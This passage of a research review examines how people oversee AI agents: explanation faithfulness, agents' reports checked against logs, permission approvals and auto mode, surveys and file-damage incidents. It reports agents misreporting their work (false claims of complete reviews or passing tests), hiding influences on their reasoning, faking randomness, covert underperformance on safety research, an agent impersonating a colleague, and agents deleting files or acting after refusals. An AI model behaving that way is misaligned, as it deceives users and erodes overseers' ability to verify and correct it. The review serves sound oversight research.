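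Asking users questions can have a side effect, however. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. An AI assistant made a recommendation for each decision, and for half the participants it first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement that remained visible on the screen.

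| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. Again, their behaviour changed, but their reported general trust in the assistant was no higher.

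Part of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant followed the preferences one group had given, while the other group got options picked at random and had more reason to ask for changes. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph with the mistake, people accepted it 66% of the time after questions and 57% of the time without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

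More worryingly, people who answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part the questions had covered, but 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. As an example of a mistake elsewhere, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, respect the answer, and then recommend a lock that would arrive a week after the deadline. People seem to have taken a question about one part of the task as a sign that the assistant had dealt with that part.

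These were recommendations, so people could still reject them without losing anything. If the same thing happens with agents that act, a traveller who has just answered a question about baggage may look less closely at the baggage charge on the final screen.

None of these experiments compares agents that ask questions before acting with agents that show their choices afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that agents could often display alternatives at the end instead of interrupting people, but they tested path maps against a single result, not against questions. Zheng and colleagues compared an assistant that asked questions with one that didn't, and neither group saw a list of the assistant's choices. The lower deference in one study and the higher acceptance in the other therefore don't show which method is better.

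Whether it is quicker for an agent to ask about its choices beforehand or show them afterwards depends on how often it guesses wrong. Suppose an agent has to make 12 choices, and the user takes 15 seconds to answer a question about each. Asking then takes three minutes every time. Reading a list of the choices afterwards might take one minute, plus ten minutes to redo the work if one of them was unwelcome. Showing is then quicker on average if the agent has to redo fewer than one run in five. Showing would therefore work better when the agent knows its user well, and asking would work better when the user is new and has unusual needs.

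Some choices also come up only during the run, such as what to do when the cheapest fare sells out, and no list of questions can cover them all in advance. Others concern things people can't judge until they see the options. Several participants in the first trace study changed what they wanted after seeing a menu or a partial result.

A direct comparison would give everyone the same agent and the same incomplete instructions, and randomly assign people to answer questions first, see the agent's choices afterwards, or do both. It should include a planted mistake in a part of the task that the questions cover, to test whether answering them makes people less careful, and it should measure the time spent redoing work. It would also need some tasks with a step that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. In those tasks, the agent would have to show its choices and wait for a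 reply before paying, which is almost the same as asking about them.

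## Tests of whether an agent's explanation is true

Most experiments on how people use explanations don't check whether the explanations are true. A false explanation can still persuade, because readers judge it by whether it is clear and sounds sensible, and neither depends on how the system made its choice. If the flight assistant bought the 6 a.m. ticket only because it was first on the list, "it was the cheapest direct flight" is a false explanation of the purchase, even if the ticket was the cheapest.

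Before the purchase, the traveller can compare fares and ignore the assistant's stated reason. Afterwards, the reason mainly helps the traveller decide what to do next, such as whether to let the assistant book the return flight, how to change the instructions, or whom to ask for a refund. A false reason can mislead the traveller about all of these decisions. If the assistant chose the ticket because it was listed first, it may buy an expensive one whenever a website puts it at the top.

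### Three kinds of record

An agent's user may see the text the model wrote before acting, the model's later account of what it did, or the log of tool calls.

| Record | What produces it | What it can establish about actions | What it can establish about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The model, before it acts | What the model said it would do | Some of the factors behind the action, perhaps not all |
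| Later account | The model, after it acts | Nothing until someone checks it | Nothing by itself |
| Log of tool calls | The software that runs the agent | Which calls the agent made and what came back | What information the agent had, but not what it relied on |

The last cell follows *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which examines whether agents have gathered enough evidence before they change something. A log can disprove an explanation more easily than it can confirm one. If the assistant says it compared three websites and the log shows only one, the explanation is false. Even if the log shows all three, the assistant may have taken the first fare on the list.

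Users often don't see the original reasoning text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead. A summary can leave out a factor that the original mentioned.

### Planting a factor

Researchers can't directly read a language model's reasons from its internal calculations, so they create cases in which they know one of the reasons. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

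In a 2025 study, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before they answer, acknowledge hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and also depended on the hint. Larger models did not do consistently better.

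| What the hint said | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which hints were used and how the responses were scored. Young's main measure used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which also accepted certain keywords as an acknowledgement, raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's main measure, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more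 explicit, which may explain the difference, but the judge may also have been more lenient or the model may have changed between the studies.

In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt only told them to select an answer, which may explain the omission. A user who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

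The test can only detect that a model left out the planted factor. A model that mentions the professor may still omit something else that mattered.

### Factors that arrive through a tool

An agent also finds information that its user never mentioned, for example in emails or browsing history. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether models disclose the influence of such information as readily as that of information in the user's message. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received signs of the user's views, worded identically, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

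Gema and colleagues required a model's reasoning to say that it was adapting its answer to the user's views, not just to mention them. All 15 models did this less often when the information about those views came through a tool than when it came in a message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also said so less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated them. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed the gap between messages and tools for only seven of the 15.

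The flight assistant could easily do the same. It might choose a 6 a.m. flight because it found an old email in which the traveller praised an early one, but mention only the price in its explanation. The experiment was simpler than a booking, though, because the researchers wrote the single tool call themselves and the models answered a question instead of acting. When an answer matched the user's views, the model might also have given the same answer without knowing them, although the researchers excluded cases in which it took a firm position without that information.

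The factor can also be the model's own preference. In an example from *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had to choose at random between climbing a mountain and spending an evening at a nightclub, using a tool that reports the time. It had rated the mountain much higher. The model checked the time before deciding what an even number would mean, and the mountain won whichever rule it chose. The log would contain a real call to the clock, which makes the false claim of randomness more convincing.

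### Does the reasoning steer the action?

A stated reason can be incomplete and still affect what the agent does. Researchers test for this effect by changing the reasoning text and checking whether the action changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt for one decision with the start of the reasoning from another. On average, the model gave the action that belonged to the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the action that belonged to the prompt 0.13 to 0.17, so the reasoning clearly influenced the model's choice in this test.

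The sentence a reader would pick out as the reason may not be the part of an agent's reasoning that affects its action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small models on whether to move a file that might be locked. Their actions largely followed the reasoning they received. But editing only the statements about the lock in a model's own reasoning changed the action in just one pair of cases.

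The link between explanation and action was even weaker in a robot. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) changed words such as "grasp" to "release" in the text that a robot's control model wrote before moving. The command to the gripper differed in 18.8% of the edited stretches of movement, less than when the researchers replaced the text with gibberish. Someone who read "release" would therefore have learned little about what the gripper was about to do.

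When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that a fact was missing, *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tests the reason by adding the fact and asking again. In the paper's opening example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's stated reason for rejecting a film was that the profile didn't mention the director's death, and this reason passed the test. Likewise, if the flight assistant's stated reason for rejecting the 9 a.m. flight is that the baggage rules were missing, the company that sells the assistant can add the rules and run the search again.

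### Final reports compared with the log

An agent's account of its actions is easier to test than its account of its reasons, because it can be checked against the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and describe how they had done it. All the files fitted within each model's input limit. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared nowhere else. The table shows results for four of the models and for all twelve combined, as percentages of runs.

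| Model | Read something from every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader, either by not mentioning the skipped files or by making a false claim. A targeted search that skips some files can be a sensible way to review code. But agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file. Someone reading such a false claim would have had less reason to look for those defects.

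Ordinary programming sessions produce false reports too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated the task's success. In one case, an agent said its change would ensure that missing database tables existed. The agent had made the edit, but the new code skipped every instruction for creating a table because each began with a comment. A log of edits would have supported the report, and the user found the fault only by restarting the program.

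Reports also leave out most of what the agent did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied more than 5,000 sessions and found that the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. This is partly unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Statements such as "All tests pass" when the log showed no test run were more worrying.

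Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Their measure produces part of this pattern. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report can't score closer to the plan than to the log. The finding gives good reason to check reports after a change of plan, but it doesn't show that agents misreport what they did to match their plans.

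Admissions of failure may be more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial completion. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so.

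### Building the explanation from the log

If an agent's own account is unreliable, separate software can write one from the log. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, start from a log of the agent's actions, its inputs to tools, the tools' replies, errors, any notes the agent wrote to itself, and the final answer. Their method has five steps:

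1. Software puts the log into a standard order and separates what the agent wrote from what the tools returned.
2. A language model splits the user's request into requirements. For the flight, these might be the date, the destination and a price below €300.
3. At each step, the language model judges whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and whether the log contains evidence for it. It has to point to the entries that support each judgment.
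4. Ordinary code rejects invalid pointers and compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. A requirement that the agent treats as settled without evidence gets the label "ungrounded".
5. A language model turns this report into a short text and may use only what the report contains.

Suppose the assistant pays for a ticket without opening a page that shows the total price. The explanation should state that the assistant treated the price limit as met without evidence. The assistant's own summary might give only the fare.

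Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 logs from agents that answered questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of the logs, a person built the same kind of report by hand. Judged against these, the method got 82% of the requirements right on average, while the same language model got 6% when it filled in the whole report at once. One wrong detail made a requirement count as wrong. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was small, so a stronger model might narrow the gap.

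A human judge considered all 32 of the method's final texts at least partly faithful to the log, but only 11 of 23 texts that the language model had written directly from the log. An AI judge rated the overall quality of 83% of those direct texts positively, whereas the human did so for 22%. A company that uses an AI judge to choose its explanations could therefore choose fluent but false ones.

The method accepts the agent's own notes as one kind of evidence, which is a weakness for the flight assistant. If the assistant guesses, writes "this fare includes a bag" in its notes and then acts on it, the report can label the requirement "self grounded", which counts as agreement between behaviour and evidence. The label shows that the support came from the agent, but a traveller would have to know why that matters.

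The method also doesn't recover the model's reasons. It uses the agent's next action to infer what the agent treated as settled, and the log to infer what the agent could have known. If three fares met every requirement and the assistant took the first, the explanation can show that the fare met the requirements but not why the assistant chose it over the other two.

### Reasons derived from explicit rules

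Software can work out why some agents act as they do. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules nurses. Its programmers wrote the rules and set a penalty for breaking each one, such as three points for ignoring a nurse's preferred shift. The program looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty.

A user can ask a scheduling program why a nurse called Zelda has 3 February off. The program then builds a new schedule without that day off and checks which rules it had to break. Here it had to break the rule that Zelda's first day off each week should be a Saturday, so it gives that rule as the reason. Unlike a language model's account, this reason comes from rerunning the process that made the decision.

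Even this explanation can go beyond the evidence. When the user asks why another nurse, Howard, isn't on the day shift on 8 February, the program stops its unfinished search for an alternative after five seconds and uses the latest schedule it has found. It still displays the message that "all possible schedules would violate policies", although it hasn't checked them all.

Twelve people judged these two explanations. Nine said each made sense at first reading, but five wanted more information about Howard. The survey didn't cover whether they trusted the program or could have spotted a wrong explanation.

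A language-model agent doesn't choose its steps by adding up written penalties, so this method can't explain most of what it does, only the parts that ordinary software controls. If a separate program blocks every payment above €300, it can accurately report that it blocked a €340 ticket because of the limit, but it can't explain why the agent tried to buy that ticket.

### Explaining the system as well as the model

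Even a complete explanation of the language model might not explain what the agent did. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that an agent's behaviour comes from models, memory and tools working together over time. Suppose the traveller once had to land before noon for a meeting, and the assistant saved this as a general preference. Months later, the model retrieves the note and picks the 6 a.m. flight. "The traveller prefers morning arrivals" is then a faithful account of the model's choice, but the error came from what the assistant saved to memory.

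Zhu and colleagues also explain why SHAP, a common feature attribution method, doesn't transfer to agents. SHAP compares a model's results for different combinations of inputs. This works for a loan model that can still produce a result without the applicant's age. But an agent without its browser or planner can't book anything, so most combinations of its parts give no information about who or what caused a particular mistake.

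The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. Its objection to SHAP also doesn't rule out a simpler test, changing one part instead of removing it. A company could delete the note about morning arrivals, run the same search on saved copies of the websites and see whether the assistant still picks 6 a.m. This applies the planted-factor test to the whole system. It requires a log of what the agent read from memory and which version of each part was running. Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep records this detailed. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for records of memory updates and for logs that reveal any tampering.

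### Can users tell a true account from a false one?

Palod and colleagues tested the related question of whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers. They gave 125 people science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The table's figures for wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracy.

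| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts persuade people without informing them, but in their data the full reasoning increased acceptance mainly when the answer was right. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the full reasoning or arguments on both sides. The share of wrong answers that people accepted was about six percentage points lower with arguments on both sides than with no explanation, and about one point lower with the summary. With 25 people per group, both differences could be due to chance.

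Whether an explanation is faithful is separate from whether the answer is right. The most direct evidence on faithfulness is an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues summarise. People who saw one explanation at a time rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with faithful ones. An agent's user also usually sees only one explanation and has nothing to compare it with.

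In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted omissions, contradictions and invented details into reasoning about moral situations, then showed it to 800 people. People tended to trust the reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion, even when it was flawed. A confident tone made them examine it less but hardly changed how much they said they trusted it, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

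These experiments used answers and judgments, not completed actions. For agents at work, the closest evidence is Yang and colleagues' analysis of conversations in which users challenged a false report. In those conversations, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages, compared with 18% in other sessions, and took an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out the problem. But the comparison leaves out people who believed a false report, and their trust may have been unaffected or even higher.

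None of these studies randomly gave people a true or a false explanation of the same completed action and then measured their trust. Such an experiment could show everyone the same 6 a.m. ticket bought by an assistant, tell half the real reason for the choice and half a plausible false one, and let some people in each group see the log. It should then ask them whether the assistant may book the return flight on a website where choosing for the same real reason would lead to a bad choice.

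## Surveys, usage records and incidents from deployed agents

To learn what people let an agent do with their own money and files, researchers have to ask them, examine companies' usage records or read reports of what went wrong. People's answers often differ from what they do when an agent asks for permission.

### What people say they would allow

In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 American adults what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. Only 28% said they would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase, which was one of the two most popular tasks. About 65% said they definitely would not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on. YouGov drew the sample from its opt-in panel and weighted it to represent adult citizens, and the margin of error was 3.8 percentage points.

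Among people who used AI tools at least daily, 52% would let AI negotiate for them, compared with 8% of people who never used such tools. Experience may have made the daily users more willing, but people who already trusted AI were probably also more likely to start using it every day.

Companies with an interest in the answer have paid for many of the other surveys. MediaPost's *Study* (2026) reports the highest figure in the table below, which Croud, a marketing agency, produced. PPC Land reports on a survey of Americans by HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity company. The consultancy Accenture surveyed more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries, and its results appear in Chain Store Age and in Hale (2026), *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*. The table also includes a second YouGov survey, of 1,000 Americans.

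| Survey | What the AI would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Croud | Buy things on the person's behalf | 69% open to it |
| HUMAN Security | Book travel, but ask for final approval before paying | 43% comfortable |
| YouGov, 1,000 people | Make purchases on the person's behalf | 42% very or somewhat likely to allow it |
| Accenture | Choose what to buy within set limits, after which the person pays | 32% willing |
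| YouGov, June 2026 | Negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight | 28% would definitely or probably allow it |
| HUMAN Security | Book travel deals without asking for approval | 12% comfortable |
| Accenture | Complete a purchase without the person's approval | About one in ten |

Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. Someone who is "open to" AI purchases may be imagining an approval button, which the question doesn't mention. HUMAN Security's two figures are the most informative because they come from one survey about one task. Support was 31 percentage points lower for an assistant that paid without asking. This agrees with the experiments by Schaap and colleagues, in which people accepted an algorithm less when they lost the final say, at least in imagined situations.

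*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that half of 2,026 US adults surveyed by the fraud-prevention company SEON were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested. Explaining why the agent chose a product would not address this worry, since the customer had already asked for the purchase.

The SEON survey also found that 68% of respondents used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. But EY (2026), another consultancy, found that in the previous six months only 16% of people globally had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. The samples differ, and many SEON respondents may also have counted an ordinary chatbot as an agent.

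Attitudes also depend on how much money is at stake. EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* cites a YouGov survey in which 53% of likely users would want to approve purchases under $100, and 28% would want to approve purchases of any amount. Consumers disagreed about who was responsible for an unwanted purchase, with 36% choosing the consumer and 33% the company offering the AI service.

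### What people ask to see

Surveys of shoppers mostly cover control, so they reveal little about how much shoppers want explanations. *Poll finds shoppers want approval before AI reorders household goods* (2026) describes a Harris Poll in four countries. In the US, 70% were comfortable with AI recommending household products, but many shoppers wanted to approve purchases and substitutions themselves. In Accenture's survey, 31% said a successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents. They also wanted protections such as adjustable permissions, an instant override and a clear remedy when something went wrong.

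Companies that run many agents ask for records of what the agents do. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in decisions about AI governance. Of these, 76.1% rated "transparent audit trails tracing agent logic and sources" as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% gave one of those ratings to automated safeguards that block agents from breaking company policy. Another 40% figure, for human oversight of high-impact decisions, counts only executives who rated it highly critical, so it doesn't show that executives care less about human oversight than about audit trails.

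Both researchers work at Credo AI, an AI governance company. They don't report how they recruited the executives or give the full wording of the questions. They also interviewed ten practitioners, one of whom feared that an employee without access to patients' health records could get them through an agent created by a colleague who had access. To detect this, an audit trail would need to show which permissions the agent was using at the time, which a record of its reasoning might leave out.

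Executives who say they need audit trails may want them to satisfy a regulator or to show that someone else was at fault, so their stated need is not evidence that audit trails work. To show that audit trails reduce harm, a study would have to compare similar companies with and without them and measure how quickly each finds and repairs agents' mistakes.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

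In another run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read the record could have seen the problem almost immediately.

These results don't show how well a person would do with such records. Wang and colleagues chose runs that had already failed, so they can't say how often successful runs contain similar warning signs. If many do, a reviewer would spend a lot of time on false alarms. The typical error occurred about 18% of the way through a run, so someone who read the record only at the end might learn the cause long after the best moment to stop the failure.

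### How programmers decide on permission requests

Programmers deal with agents' requests every day, and their accounts are more specific than shoppers' guesses about the future. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The agents asked to run commands, change files or use outside resources. The table shows how practitioners said they judged some of these requests.

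| Request | Practitioners' answers |
|---|---|
| Read something without changing it | 98.1% more likely to grant it than other requests |
| Act within a clearly limited area | 81.3% more likely to grant it |
| Delete files | 69.2% less likely to grant it, and 23.4% would never do so |
| Do something that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% less likely to grant it |
| Use sensitive data | 61.7% would never grant it |
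| Take full administrative control of the computer | 56.1% would never grant it |

These rules are sensible, but they work only if practitioners notice what kind of request they are handling. About 48% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, would read nothing and only test whether the result ran.

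Practitioners also adjust how they supervise an agent after granting it permission. About 69% interrupted or redirected agents mid-task, and 52% checked the result at the end. About half set limits in advance. Forty per cent sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring, and 32% paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable.

Of the participants, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent did, although 42% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Such a record can be useful after a mistake, even if nobody normally reads it. Salerno and colleagues suggest making the important actions easier to find instead of showing more of everything.

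Users may also need an explanation after they refuse an agent's request. One interviewee rejected several of an agent's requests during debugging. The agent then continued without asking, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the earlier refusals. Similarly, if a traveller refuses to let an assistant search their email for a passport number, the assistant might find the number in an old booking form. The traveller may have objected only to the email search or to any use of the number, and the assistant can't tell which from a click on "deny".

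Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general. The answers also depend on memory and on people's willingness to admit carelessness. Seventy per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, but only a record of their decisions could show whether they did.

### What usage records show

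*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of developers covering 86 agent systems in use or on trial, along with 20 detailed interviews. Among the developers who answered the question about autonomy, 68% said their agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered the question about evaluation, 74% had experts, operators or users check the agent's output.

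Many of these agents were close to advisory systems. One suggested changes that engineers then carried out themselves, and another could only write bug reports. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance, so the agent had few chances to act unexpectedly. Feedback could still be slow. If an agent made a mistake in an insurance request, people might notice only when the mistake delayed a patient's approval or cost money.

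Pan and colleagues collected these answers between April and November 2025, partly through events at the University of California, Berkeley. They advise against treating the percentages as lasting estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have since become much more capable, and developers may now let them work for longer.

A company that runs an agent can record users' behaviour directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. They could also interrupt the agent during a turn, which lasts from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

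| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when needed. This is plausible, because someone who approves every action can object at the prompt and has less reason to interrupt. But the rise in interruptions per turn doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely, since their turns may contain more actions. Suppose a new user's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains twenty. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the new user interrupts once per 100 actions and the experienced user only once per 222.

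People also interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. In Anthropic's analysis, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users took over because they had received enough help. Counting all of these interruptions as oversight overstates how often people catch errors.

Another weakness of the comparison between new and experienced users is that people who disliked the agent may have left before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remained may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

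A broader sample of nearly a million actions came from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected people who weren't there. About 0.8% of the actions, or around 8,000, seemed irreversible. A harmful action of this kind could matter more than thousands of routine edits.

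Outsiders usually can't check such figures because the company controls the records. In a later project, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, choose their own questions and analyse about 250,000 conversations. The contract allowed Anthropic to review their results for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules. Similar access to approval records could let researchers check a company's explanation of why its users click "allow".

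### The 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for the loss of attention that Mitchell and colleagues describe. In auto mode, software called a classifier reviews the risk of each action in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026.

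Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that people have stopped reading the requests. Suppose two users each see 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and each rejects 30, which gives both an approval rate of 97%. The first user rejects all ten dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones. The second rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, fewer than one dangerous request.

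Users reject plans more often than single commands, which shows that they do not approve everything they are shown. However, a programmer may reject a plan because they want a different design, whereas most single commands are probably routine and harmless. A fair comparison would need plans and commands that were equally likely to be wrong.

Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether people noticed danger. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did no harm.

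| | Rejected or blocked the dangerous command |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Only the testers | 6 |
| Only auto mode | 800 |

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit or fatigue could explain the drop. But the company didn't report in its announcement that it placed the dangerous command at random, so testers who saw 50 or more requests before it may have worked faster or approved more readily from the start.

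Paid testers in a practice environment also had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. They might have rejected more commands if a mistake could have deleted their own work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was defending a change to its product, but that can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

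The company's data from ordinary work are harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so they may have used the two modes for different kinds of work. The system may also have flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, which would make that mode look safer.

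Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Some wrote their own rules in advance about which consequences to allow, which could have spared them repeated requests. These rules blocked less overreach than either individual approvals or automated review. They chose "ask" for most of the rules, so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

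### Trust, habit and fatigue

A person may approve more requests because the agent has earned their trust, because clicking "allow" has become a habit, or because they are tired. Salerno and colleagues found examples of all three in their interviews, along with people who were in a hurry, and they warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. A traveller who approved ten baggage fees may just have been busy, and may still want the assistant to ask about the next one.

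All three can make people read less carefully, so a low catch rate isn't enough to tell which one is responsible. But they should appear at different times and respond to different changes.

| Cause | When approvals should rise | What should make people check again |
|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | After the agent has done similar tasks well | A visible mistake, a higher-stakes task or a new version that performs worse |
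| Habit | After many requests that look alike | A request that looks different |
| Fatigue | Late in a long session, even for unfamiliar requests | A break or fewer requests |

The table is a simplification, because a visible mistake may also interrupt a habit, and a well-founded decision to check less can turn into a habit when the agent changes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, people seemed more alert right after a visible failure, which either trust or habit could explain.

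To separate these causes, a company would need to record how many requests a person had seen that day and over time, how long they spent on each, how risky each one was, and how the agent's earlier actions had turned out. It could also insert harmless test requests at random points, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for reviewers, and randomly vary how often the agent asks. Fatigue would be a likely cause if detection of the test requests recovered after lunch, while earned trust would be more likely if detection fell only for the kinds of task the agent had done well.

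One Anthropic study uses records that follow people over hundreds of sessions but don't show whether the actions they approved were right. The other is an experiment with a known right answer, in which each tester was followed for only one session. A study that combined long-term records with known right answers could also test whether an explanation affects a tired user differently from one who has good reason to trust the agent.

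### Reports of damaged files

The harm that approval is meant to prevent does occur. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 identified a weakness without showing that it had caused damage. The reports describe deleted home directories, overwritten work and leaked passwords.

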